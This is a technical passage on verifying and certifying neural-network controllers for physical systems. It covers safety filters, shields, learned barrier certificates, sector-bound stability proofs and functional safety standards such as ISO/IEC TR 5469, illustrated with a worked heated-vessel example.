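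The vessel's filter is a switching filter. A barrier version could allow the margin below 60 °C to shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per step, which requires u ≤ 2 − 0.2x. Starting from 58 °C, this filter would change the first command, but only from −3.5 to −3.6. After six steps of the worst disturbance, the vessel would be at 58.9 °C instead of 59.8 °C.

In formal methods the same idea is a shield. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain it with a train at position x that must stop before a point e on the track. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

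x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

Here v is the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate and T the longest time until the next decision. The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated until that decision and then braked. For example, a train travelling at 20 m/s that accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and has a controller that decides once a second needs just over 230 metres of clear track. An expert proves, in a logic designed for programs that control physical systems, that any controller obeying the rule stops the train in time, however long it runs. A learned controller can then optimise speed, energy use and comfort, and the shield overrides any acceleration that breaks the rule.

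Safety engineers use protection layers, such as a nuclear reactor's trip system or railway signals that switch to "stop" when equipment detects a failure. A protection layer usually monitors the plant without checking how the controller produced its output.

| Version | What triggers it | What it guarantees | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex and ASTM F3269 | The monitor finds that the complex function is about to leave its permitted bounds | A trusted controller takes over in time | Assurance of the monitor, the switch and the fallback |
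| Safety filter | The state reaches the edge of an invariant set, or a command would take it outside | The modelled state never leaves the set | A proof of invariance, a limit on disturbances and an accurate measurement of the state |
| Shield | A command breaks a rule derived from a proof | Every execution of the model meets the requirement | The proof, and reasons to believe the model |
| Protection layer | A measured quantity crosses a threshold | The layer acts when needed, with a stated probability of failure | Failure rates, independence from the controller and a controlled development process |

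Only the protection layer's guarantee normally accounts for the chance that the layer's own equipment fails. The filter and the shield can act more precisely because they use a model to predict what a particular command will do.

### A wrong model or a wrong reading

The vessel's filter uses a growth factor of 1.1. If the true factor is 1.15, the first command from 58 °C passes the test and the vessel rises to 59.7 °C. The filter then applies full cooling, but the vessel still reaches 61.2 °C. Full cooling from the start would not have helped either, because 58 °C is outside the safe set for a factor of 1.15.

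If engineers know only that the factor lies between 1.1 and 1.15, they have to design the filter for 1.15 and keep the vessel at or below 50 °C. If the factor is actually 1.1, this needlessly reduces the network's range by ten degrees. Feng and colleagues propose adaptive shields to reduce this loss. Each shield's rule contains bounds on the unknown quantities, and a statistical procedure tightens those bounds as measurements arrive. For the vessel, evidence that the factor is at most 1.12 would raise the limit from 50 to 55 °C. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy.

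A faulty thermometer can make the filter useless. If it sticks at 30 °C, the filter calculates with x = 0 and allows every command, because it predicts that even full heating will lead to no more than 35 °C. The vessel then exceeds 60 °C on the sixth step, as it would without a filter. A thermometer that reads half a degree low also lets the vessel exceed the limit. At the sixth command the filter predicts at most 59.8 °C and allows −3.5, but the real temperature rises to 60.3 °C. Engineers can allow for an error of known size by adding it to the reading before the test, but this doesn't work for a thermometer that has stopped responding.

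### Whether the network needs a safety rating

Winther and Fredriksen argue that engineers often try to prove a neural network safe when they should instead arrange the system so that nobody has to trust the network. Tests alone can't justify the level of trust that a safety function needs, so engineers who want a safe network have to restrict it to a form they can analyse, which may reduce the performance that made it attractive. The paper describes two ways of adding an untrusted network to an existing plant.

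In one case, the plant already has an independent safety function, like the vessel's trip. Engineers keep the old control logic, which for the vessel would be the hand-written rule, and add a monitor that decides in every cycle whether the network or the old logic controls the plant. If the network gives bad commands, the worst result should be an unnecessary shutdown, which is a problem of reliability, not safety. The only addition the safety argument needs is evidence that the network and the monitor can't interfere with the trip. For the vessel, the network, monitor and rule together would have to meet the target set earlier for the network, at most one call on the trip in ten years.

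In the other case there is no separate safety function, so the monitor and the old logic have to keep the plant safe. Engineers must then show that the monitor hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old logic can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the network nor the monitor can disable the old logic. The monitor and the old logic need a rating, but the network still does not. Winther and Fredriksen add that this works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

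The vessel's two-case proof supports their reasoning, since it makes no assumption about the network. But the argument then requires proof about other components instead, and these can be hard to build.

Runtime assurance works only if a fallback exists. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could keep its lane by following a cable laid in the road, and could avoid collisions with radar or lidar and a few simple rules. But a carmaker can't count on cables in every road, and simple rules may not help if the software can't tell what the sensors have detected, as in the Uber crash. Winther and Fredriksen accept that very capable AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving. In the wheeled-robot experiment, Yang and colleagues assumed that their obstacle-avoidance controller was safe. They also note that it could leave the robot in a position from which the network can't recover.

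The monitor also needs reliable measurements. If it shares a thermometer with the network and that thermometer sticks, both receive the wrong temperature, so the vessel's trip must have its own thermometer. Independent measurement is harder to arrange for a machine that steers by camera. If the monitor can only get pedestrians' positions from a second neural network, that network is part of the safety function, and the problem of how to rate a neural network for safety arises again.

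Frequent overrides also reduce performance. After the sixth command in the vessel example, the network's command of −3.5 is acceptable only below about 59.5 °C. While the disturbance lasts, the filter overrides 11 commands in a row, lets one through and overrides the next 29. The vessel stays safe, but the network has almost no influence on how it runs. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, when the tool computed 10 steps ahead, the backup controller was in charge for 27% of the time and the journey took about 78 seconds. When it computed 30 steps ahead, those figures rose to 32% and about 89 seconds. Computing further ahead made the resulting region larger and looser, so the system switched to the backup controller sooner than it needed to.

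This drawback arises partly because designers usually add the filter after training, so the network never learns to work with it. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) build the barrier condition into the network's final layer and train everything together. If a proposed command breaks the condition, the layer replaces it with a permitted one. For the vessel at 55 °C, where the limit on heating is 1.5, a proposal of 3 would become 1.5. The network also learns how fast the safety margin may shrink, which designers otherwise set by hand. In a simulation of a very simple moving system, the method achieved a lower value of the cost function than an ordinary filter with fixed settings and never violated the constraints on which it was trained. However, it requires a valid barrier function from the start, and the paper does not address how to find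 one.

Finding the safe set may take the most work. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game and computes the largest possible safe set. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Barrier functions take little computation to use once found, but no general method exists for constructing them, and handmade ones often exclude much of the safe set. Hess and colleagues warn that certifying the set can take as much effort as validating the controller that the filter supervises. The filter then saves little work, although it still protects against later changes to the network.

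### Certificates that a network proposes

Learning a certificate automates the search for such a function. In continuous time, a barrier function has to meet three conditions: it is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. A learner adjusts a network until the conditions hold at a finite set of sample states. A verifier, usually an SMT solver, then searches the whole range of states for one where a condition fails. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, the function is a certificate.

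The vessel shows why checking samples isn't enough. With the weak controller u = −0.12x, the candidate B(x) = |x| − 30 is a certificate if no single step can take the deviation from within 30 to beyond it. The learner checks every fifth degree from 5 to 55 °C. From these temperatures, the next deviation can be at most 25.5, so the candidate looks correct. The verifier searches from 0 to 60 °C and finds a counterexample at 59.8 °C, from which the vessel could reach 60.2 °C. The learner adds this temperature to its samples and strengthens the controller to u = −0.14x, still limited to between −4 and 4. The verifier then finds no counterexample, so the vessel provably stays between 0 and 60 °C.

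In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together, a controller and a barrier function. Their running example is a car that must follow a straight line at constant speed. It starts within 1 unit of the line and roughly aligned with it, and must never be more than 5 units away or point more than 90 degrees away from the line's direction. The controller had 5 hidden neurons and the barrier function had 10. They trained on a grid of about 65,000 states and needed no simulated journeys. The resulting controllers usually respected the safety limits but sometimes performed poorly in other respects, such as stability, because the basic barrier conditions cover only safety.

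Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, extended the cycle to properties such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. Their tool, Fossil 2.0, also samples points around each counterexample and moves towards the state where the violation is worst. For the weak controller above, this search would lead from 59.8 to 60 °C. They ran every benchmark ten times with different random starting weights, and the times below are for the successful runs.

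| Property to prove | State variables | Control inputs | Mean time, seconds | Longest time, seconds | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Convergence from a given set | 2 | None | 1.17 | 2.59 | 50% |
| Convergence from a given set | 3 | 3 | 39.1 | 287.9 | 100% |
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 11.9 | 51.1 | 90% |
| Safety | 8 | None | 52.0 | 70.6 | 70% |
| Reach a target, avoid obstacles, then remain | 2 | 2 | 27.0 | 101.2 | 100% |

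These times are short for proofs that, unlike most reachability results, cover all future time. The systems in the table are small, though. The eight-variable system has no controller to design, and those with a controller have at most three variables. Almost all the controllers that Edwards and colleagues synthesised are linear. The neural networks in these experiments mostly supply the certificate, so the results provide only limited evidence about neural controllers.

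Verification can take nearly all the time. For the 39-second problem with three variables, learning took 0.03 seconds on average and the solver took almost all the rest. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic generally don't scale well to more dimensions, and suggest replacing them with the bound-propagation tools used to verify networks. One of their two solvers can also return false counterexamples, which nearly violate a condition but don't, so the cycle may continue even after it has found a valid certificate. Edwards and colleagues stop the cycle after 25 rounds, or 100 for certificates made of two functions, so a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

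The algorithms have improved quickly. On one barrier problem, the previous version of Fossil succeeded in half its runs and took 102 seconds on average, while the new version succeeded in every run and took 14. Rewarding the controller for steering directly towards the target raised the success rate on the harder control problems from 80% to 97%.

Most learned controllers still have no certificate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the closed-loop guarantees that different learning methods can give. It lists the guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without the plant's equations, as "none intrinsic". A designer who wants a proof for such a controller has to add a certificate or a filter, and both normally require a model of the plant.

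### Treating the network as a bounded nonlinearity

Control theorists can also prove stability without a second network or a search through the first one's units. They replace the network with a simple inequality that its output satisfies, and prove that the loop is stable for every function that satisfies the same inequality. Engineers developed the mathematics before modern neural networks existed, for valves and amplifiers whose exact response they did not know.

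Suppose that for every deviation up to 20, the network's command lies somewhere between −0.6x and −0.2x. Control theorists call this region a sector. They write it as a quadratic constraint:

(u + 0.6x)(−0.2x − u) ≥ 0.

The product is positive when u lies between the two lines and negative when it lies outside. The hand-written rule satisfies the constraint. It follows −0.6x near the target, and at a deviation of 20 its maximum cooling of 4 is exactly 0.2 times the deviation.

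To prove stability without disturbance, take x² as the Lyapunov function and add three times the constraint to its change over one step:

(1.1x + u)² − x² + 3(u + 0.6x)(−0.2x − u) = −0.15x² − 0.2xu − 2u².

The right side is negative for every x and u unless both are zero. The added term is never negative for a command inside the sector, so x² must fall at every step. This proves that the deviation converges to zero from anywhere within 20 degrees of the target, for the hand-written rule and for any network in the sector.

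The multiplier 3 was easy to find by hand. For larger systems, an optimiser can efficiently search for suitable multipliers and a Lyapunov function together. An engineer can also write constraints for individual units instead of the whole network. For example, a ReLU unit with input z and output y satisfies y(z − y) = 0, because y is always either zero or z. Constraints on every unit describe the network more closely but make the optimisation problem larger.

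The drawback is that the proof ignores everything else about the network. With the disturbance included, the sector guarantees only that the next deviation is at most 1 more than 0.9 times the present one, so the long-run deviation could reach 10. Under the hand-written rule it is at most 2. A harmless flaw can also invalidate the proof. The earlier rule that heats at full power between 40.0 and 40.1 °C never endangers the vessel, but it leaves the sector. Any network that outputs even a tiny command at exactly 30 °C also leaves the sector, because the constraint requires u to be zero there. In practice, engineers would shift the target to the point where that network settles.

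Schoellig and colleagues list local sector bounds among the ways to guarantee stability when a network models the plant. The same kind of bound works when the network is the controller. The method suits small, smooth controllers near a target. An SMT-based search can represent an irregular network more exactly, but it may not finish.

### From a proof to a safety case

All these proofs are about a model, whereas a safety engineer has to show that the risk of harm is tolerable. The main contribution of Hess and colleagues is to show where a safety filter enters that calculation. They write the rate of harm as a product of four factors, which has to stay within an acceptance criterion:

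rate of hazardous behaviour × P(critical event) × P(loss of control) × P(severe harm).

Each probability is conditional on the previous event having happened. A filter does not change the first factor, because the network may perform as badly as before. It affects the third, the probability that neither a person nor a system can control the critical event. If the model and the measurements are exact, the proof shows that this factor is zero.

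For the vessel, suppose the network issues a dangerous command 50 times a year. One in ten of these coincides with a temperature and disturbance that would cause overheating, and one in ten uncontrolled events injures someone. The expected number of injuries per year is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, times the probability of losing control. If society tolerates one injury in 10,000 years, the probability of losing control may be at most 1 in 5,000. It is zero according to the theorem about the filter, but if the thermometer has jammed in one in every 1,000 such events, the filter fails at least that often, which is five times the limit. The engineers would need a better thermometer or the independent trip.

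For this calculation, the control theorist proves that the third factor is zero under stated assumptions, and the safety engineer estimates how often those assumptions fail. Hess and colleagues call the value of zero an idealisation because the assumptions can fail. They also point out that the filter enforces only the limits it is given. Engineers still have to identify the hazards and define the conditions under which the system may operate.

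Hess and colleagues also expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a class of situations that engineers would otherwise test one by one. They have not measured this reduction and leave that to future research. It is plausible for the vessel, where two lines of algebra replace any number of test runs with different networks. It is much less certain for a car, where most of the effort may go into checking that the sensors and the model are good enough for the proof to apply.

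They consider safe sets suitable for the safety cases that the car industry's standards require, but they do not name a safety case that contains one. One of them, Ben-Micha Piscol, gives the integration of safety filters into safety cases as his research topic, which suggests that most of this work remains to be done. Winther and Fredriksen sketch the safety argument for a supervised network, also without an approved example. They cite a worked safety case, but it is for a machine learning system that detects wildfires from satellite images and controls nothing. Many safety cases are confidential, so one may already rely on a proof of this kind. The nearest public precedent is NASA's clearance of the F-15, for which the engineers relied on simulated failures of the network, not on a proof that the limiter would always work.

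## Standards that admit learned components

A safety case has to convince an assessor, and assessors work from published standards. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. According to its text, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, mature functional safety standards did not yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. TR 5469 is one of several documents that have begun to change this.

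| Document | What it is | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI in and around safety functions | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Planned successor, with requirements | Part 1 became a registered project in May 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard on formal methods for the robustness of networks | Published 2023 |
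| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance on machine learning in aviation | Published March 2024; a first rule proposal followed in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Joint process standard for aviation | Still a draft in 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law | Adopted 2023, to apply from January 2027 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Revision of the general functional safety standard | In preparation when TR 5469 appeared |

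The documents differ in how binding they are. The Machinery Regulation binds every manufacturer who sells in the European Union, while a specification binds only companies that claim to follow it. TR 5469, which BSI lists as current, contains guidance and no requirements. Ladkin points out that the difference between guidance and requirements matters less outside the standards world, because courts treat even IEC's guidance as a sign of what the profession considers good practice.

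### How TR 5469 sorts networks

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role in the plant and by how well existing methods can handle it. The roles range from A, where AI is inside the safety system, to D, where it can't affect safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It makes decisions inside the safety system | A network that decides when to trip |
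| A2 | It is inside the safety system but makes no decisions | A network that reports a drifting thermometer |
| B1, B2 | Engineers use it only during development | A network that helps them choose the trip's threshold |
| C | It is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | The learned controller behind the independent trip |
| D | It is outside, and engineers have isolated it | A network on a separate computer that forecasts energy use |

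The vessel's controller fits level C almost exactly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' example of that level is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the target for the controller was that the trip would have to act at most once in ten years.

The other scale has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, but suitable ones exist. For Class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough, so the classification provides no way to use it except at level D. A system can contain more than one class. For example, its matrix-multiplication library may be Class I, while the trained model that uses the library is Class II or III.

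A network's class therefore depends partly on what engineers have shown about it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, engineers can treat a trained model as Class I if they analyse its parameters after training and apply validated engineering knowledge to them. The vessel's two-unit network would qualify easily, because a control engineer can read its few numbers and check what they do. A network of a thousand units is harder to classify. A verifier might prove that it satisfies κ(x) ≤ 29 − 1.1x at every temperature, but the proof wouldn't help engineers understand its weights. The drafters don't settle whether a proof of one property is enough for Class I.

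An annex that goes through the software techniques of IEC 61508 one by one calls formal proof "hardly possible for the whole AI application" because of the amount of code. This is too pessimistic for small controllers. CERN's engineers needed only minutes to check every possible input of their cooling-tower network, although the check covered only the network and not the tower it controls.

### The properties it asks for

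Under TR 5469, engineers choose properties for each application rather than working from one fixed list. They link the properties to methods and set acceptance criteria, which become part of the safety argument. The Bureau of Indian Standards includes two worked examples. One is a neural network that processes camera images in a car. Its properties include whether engineers can specify what a pedestrian looks like, whether the network generalises, and whether it is operating on the kind of data it was trained on. The other is a network in a warehouse robot that turns camera images into a map of distances, which the robot uses to decide whether to stop.

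Both networks are used for perception, not control. The lists of properties include robustness and confidence, but not the convergence of a control loop or the invariance of a set.

The document uses "stability" to mean that results stay the same when the input varies slightly. For applications with demanding requirements, it mentions calculating the maximum safe radius, which is the largest change in the input that cannot change the result. A verifier can compute this radius. A Lyapunov proof establishes a different property. For example, a controller that always commands zero is perfectly stable in the document's sense, even if the system it controls is unstable in the control-theoretic sense.

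The drafters borrow pairwise coverage from software testing. Suppose engineers describe the vessel's test cases by five temperature bands, four thermometer conditions and three levels of disturbance. That makes 60 combinations, but 20 well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair of values. Pairwise coverage is a sensible way to find gaps in a dataset, but it does not test sequences, so it can miss failures that take several steps to develop. With a thermometer stuck at 30 °C, for example, the vessel overheats only on the 15th step.

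In these standards, control theory applies to the supervisor around the network. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that limiting a network's output according to its current input is usually inappropriate for a plant with dynamics, because the plant does not respond instantly. It recommends designing the limits with barrier functions and an invariant set instead. The vessel's limit on the command works because it was derived from an invariant set. When a monitor switches control to a backup, engineers must also make sure that inertia or instability can't carry the plant into danger afterwards.

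An invariance proof would therefore count as evidence for the supervisor, but the number 1.1 would still need support. The drafters want evidence that a simulator matches the real world before anyone relies on its results, and an assessor could reasonably ask for the same evidence about the plant model used in a proof.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 relies on a description of AI that does not fit a controller. One passage in TR 5469 describes AI as a combination of a model, which contains knowledge, and an algorithm, which draws conclusions from the model and further inputs, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. This description suits some systems well, such as a theorem prover that hands questions about arithmetic to a specialised procedure.

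Ladkin then draws an adaptive controller. Sensors measure a vehicle and its surroundings, a model component combines the measurements, and the controller turns the result into commands. The vehicle responds, which changes what the sensors measure next. The controller never queries the model, because its designers decided in advance what information it receives. All its inputs come from the model. Ladkin accepts that both features could be special cases of the picture in TR 5469. But the controller outputs commands rather than a prediction, which he calls an "irreconcilable difference".

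Ladkin also objects to the role of the algorithm. The passage he quotes describes the algorithm as ordinary software that, much like a software library, contains little knowledge of the application's goals, and that existing standards can often deal with. An adaptive controller, by contrast, embodies those goals, contains the neural network and may cause harm if it issues a wrong command. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately treat the functional safety of adaptive controllers.

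The argument about predictions is weak. Ladkin himself notes that a prediction is only one example of an output and that he has not explored others. At 35 °C the vessel's network outputs −3, and it calculates that number the same way whether the number is displayed as a forecast or sent to the cooling valve as a command. An architecture that allows one use can therefore allow the other.

The passage Ladkin quotes also differs from the one that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, perhaps because he quoted an earlier version (he once refers to "the draft TR"). In the adopted version, AI combines a model with its parameters. Training produces the parameters, which hold the knowledge, and the model uses them to compute an output. This describes the vessel's network quite well, because its weights hold what it has learned about cooling and the code that multiplies and adds resembles a library.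 The drafters also call parameters that nobody can understand a major challenge for functional safety, so they don't claim that existing standards cover them. Most of Ladkin's objections to the algorithm therefore don't apply to the adopted wording.

Another flaw in his comparison is that the two boxes labelled "model" have little in common. The model in his control loop represents the vehicle's present state and changes at every step, whereas the knowledge in a trained network stays the same until someone retrains it or the network adapts.

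The Bureau of Indian Standards concedes in a note that the main diagram leaves out the feedback loops of systems that change the real-world situation. This omission is serious because it also affects the evidence. The statistical methods in TR 5469 assume that test data resemble operational data, but a controller's actions change the data it receives.

Suppose engineers test the vessel's network on records made under the hand-written rule, which keeps the temperature between 28 and 32 °C. They find that its commands are always 0.5 too high and accept the error as small. In the loop, this error adds to the disturbance at every step:

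x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6x(t) + 0.5 + w(t).

If w stays at +1, the temperature climbs towards 33 °C, which is outside the range of the test data. If the network performs worse there, its errors may push the temperature even further outside that range. A proof about the loop, or a test with the plant included, would expose this problem, but more records of the same kind would not.

Learning in operation is another real gap. The classification in TR 5469 allows it only at level D, and at every other level training must end before use. NASA's F-15 networks changed their weights in flight, but they would fall under level C because their errors could trigger the safety limiter. Another passage in TR 5469 is less strict, advising very careful consideration before anyone uses such systems at levels A to C. Ladkin's conclusion is therefore largely right for controllers that keep learning, although his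 main argument for it fails.

Ladkin's own proposal would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs in its operating range. He defines accuracy as agreement with the real-world answer, but a command usually has no such answer. At 55 °C, for example, the vessel's network may heat at 1.5 or cool at 4, and either command keeps the temperature at or below 60 °C. An invariance proof would show that both commands are acceptable, but not that either is accurate. For a controller, the definition needs a condition on what the command does to the plant.

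### Dividing the work into three layers

McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, avoid the question of what AI consists of and ask who should do what. They divide the work into three layers:

- **System safety.** Safety engineers and specialists in the application identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them and assemble the safety case.
- **Machine-learning safety.** Machine learning specialists collect data, train the model and show that it meets those requirements.
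- **Software engineering.** Software safety specialists apply coding rules and analysis tools to the program.

The safety layer passes requirements to the machine-learning layer, and the two lower layers return evidence.

McDermid and Jia's example is a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its outputs is the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. They found that the first trained version recommended a step-to-step change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute for 35% of patients. In the hospital records used for comparison, clinicians made such a change for 2.6% of patients.

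Part of the cause was that the state, the system's description of a patient, did not include the previous dose, so the system could not detect a sudden change. McDermid and Jia added the difference in dose to the state and gave the cost function a penalty for large changes in dose. The share fell to 7.87%.

That is a large improvement, but it is still three times the clinicians' rate. The safety requirement was only to reduce the rate to something closer to the clinicians', so it didn't include a numerical threshold that the new version could fail, which an assessor would want. A filter outside the network could cap every change at 0.75 and bring the rate to zero, although clinicians evidently consider a larger change necessary for some patients. McDermid and Jia suggest a separate monitor for systems in which designers can't build the constraint into training.

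They checked the software layer with a tool that searches Python code for programming errors and poor style. A clean result supports the claim that the program does what its authors wrote, but it isn't evidence about the doses.

None of the layers has an obvious place for a plant model. This matters little for sepsis, where nobody has reliable equations for the patient. For the vessel, however, the safety layer would need the theorem that the temperature stays below 60 °C. The machine-learning layer would have to supply the network property that the theorem depends on, and a control engineer would have to supply and justify the growth factor. The layered model could accommodate this work only if someone added a role for the control engineer.

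A verifier's result fits more easily. McDermid and Jia doubt that anyone can write a full formal specification for a machine-learning system, but they think partial specifications are possible for critical safety properties. The vessel's limit on the command is a partial specification of this kind.

McDermid and Jia also doubt that safety integrity levels suit the machine-learning layer, because they see no obvious way to rank machine-learning methods by how much each reduces risk, as the levels require. They think the levels might still work at the software layer. They also note that safety targets apply to the whole system, so redundant and diverse components may close part of the gap between those targets and machine-learning error rates.

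### The planned successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements under the number TS 22440. A project for a single document closed on 6 May 2024, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. Part 1, titled "Requirements", entered the work programme the same day, according to the standards catalogue Genorma. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects.

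BSI summarises the scope as three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in a system protected by a conventional safety function, and as a tool to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. The second is runtime assurance. The scope of TR 5469 did not include the word "verify", and its addition could matter for learned certificates. With these, the network's mistakes are harmless as long as the solver is sound, so engineers have to show that the solver is sound.

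The omission of the closed loop also matters more when guidance becomes requirements. An engineer can ignore guidance that does not fit a controller, but a company that claims to follow a specification has to meet its requirements. Whether the specification calls for testing a network alone or with its plant would therefore affect what an assessor can demand.

### Road vehicles and network robustness

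ISO/PAS 8800 has a narrower scope than TS 22440. Part of it applies the ISO 26262 series to the development of AI systems (ISO, 2024). It also covers performance insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448. Its approach therefore comes mainly from safety engineering, with additional work on datasets and training.

A carmaker following the specification builds an assurance argument, which can include several kinds of proof. An invariance proof for a braking filter could support the claim that a car stops before an obstacle, if the carmaker also has evidence about the brakes and the measured distance. A verifier's result could support a narrower claim about how the network responds to small changes in its input. Neither would show that the dataset contains enough examples of pedestrians at night.

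Of these standards, ISO/IEC 24029 has the clearest role for verification tools. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' summary, its first part divides robustness tests into statistical, formal and empirical types. For the vessel, a statistical test would measure how often a half-degree reading error changes the command by more than 0.3. A formal test would prove that this never happens within a stated range. An empirical test could have an experienced operator judge the network's behaviour in trials.

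The second part of the standard covers formal methods. A robustness proof from a tool such as α,β-CROWN is the kind of evidence it was written for. The engineer still has to explain why a change of 0.3 in the command is acceptable, which depends on how the plant responds.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model. The traceability that DO-178C relies on does not work for weights, so learning assurance adds requirements for the data, the training process and checks on the trained model. Software engineers then implement the model and test it again.

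The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It applies to models that finish learning before they enter service, and it leaves reinforcement learning to later work. The guidance can therefore apply to a network that learned from examples to imitate model predictive control or a lookup table, but it would not cover a network with identical weights trained by reinforcement learning.

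EASA also uses "stability" to mean that a small change in a model's input causes only a small change in its output. Formal methods can provide evidence of this. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied these methods in a joint project that reported in 2023. They used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. That network issues no commands, so the project did not have to deal with a closed loop. Engineers would still use established flight-control methods, alongside learning assurance, to show that an aircraft under a learned controller is stable in flight.

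In November 2025 EASA began to turn its guidance into rules by opening a first proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, have been jointly drafting a process standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Like EASA, they restricted the first edition to models that do not learn in service. The draft separates designing the trained model from implementing it. Machine learning engineers describe the finished model precisely, and software engineers then implement that description under rules like those of DO-178C.

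Under this separation, a verifier's result serves as evidence about the model's design. The result applies to the aircraft only if the implementation computes the same function. Even a rounding difference between the training computer and the flight computer could invalidate the proof. A proof about the control loop therefore depends on both verification of the design and tests of the implementation.

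### Machinery and process plants

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning. The rule applies where the learned part performs a safety function, so it would not normally cover a learned controller behind a conventional safety device.

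The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers frozen networks. Training produced their behaviour, which suggests that it does, but they no longer evolve once the machine is in use. A company that wants to avoid the independent assessment has a reason to read the rule as excluding them.

The Regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour not act outside its defined task and movement space. For a robot arm in a fenced cell, this is close to requiring an invariant set. The arm must stay inside the cell and never move too fast near the fence to stop in time. A barrier function whose conditions account for the arm's speed and braking would be direct evidence of compliance, provided the model and sensors meet the usual conditions. Verifying the network alone would not be enough, because the requirement concerns where the arm goes.

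No equivalent of the Regulation covers controlling the temperature of a chemical vessel. The process industry relies on IEC 61511, which, according to the CERN group, still did not cover neural networks for safety functions in 2025. The more general IEC 61508 has only its old entry on AI for fault correction. The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that this entry is under review for future editions, in line with the work of the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

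A process plant owner who wants a network to act as the trip would therefore have to build most of the safety argument without guidance from the industry's own standard. The argument is much easier to make if the network stays outside the safety function. IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 both recommend formal methods, so the two-case proof of the vessel's filter could count as evidence under the existing rules, whatever the network does.
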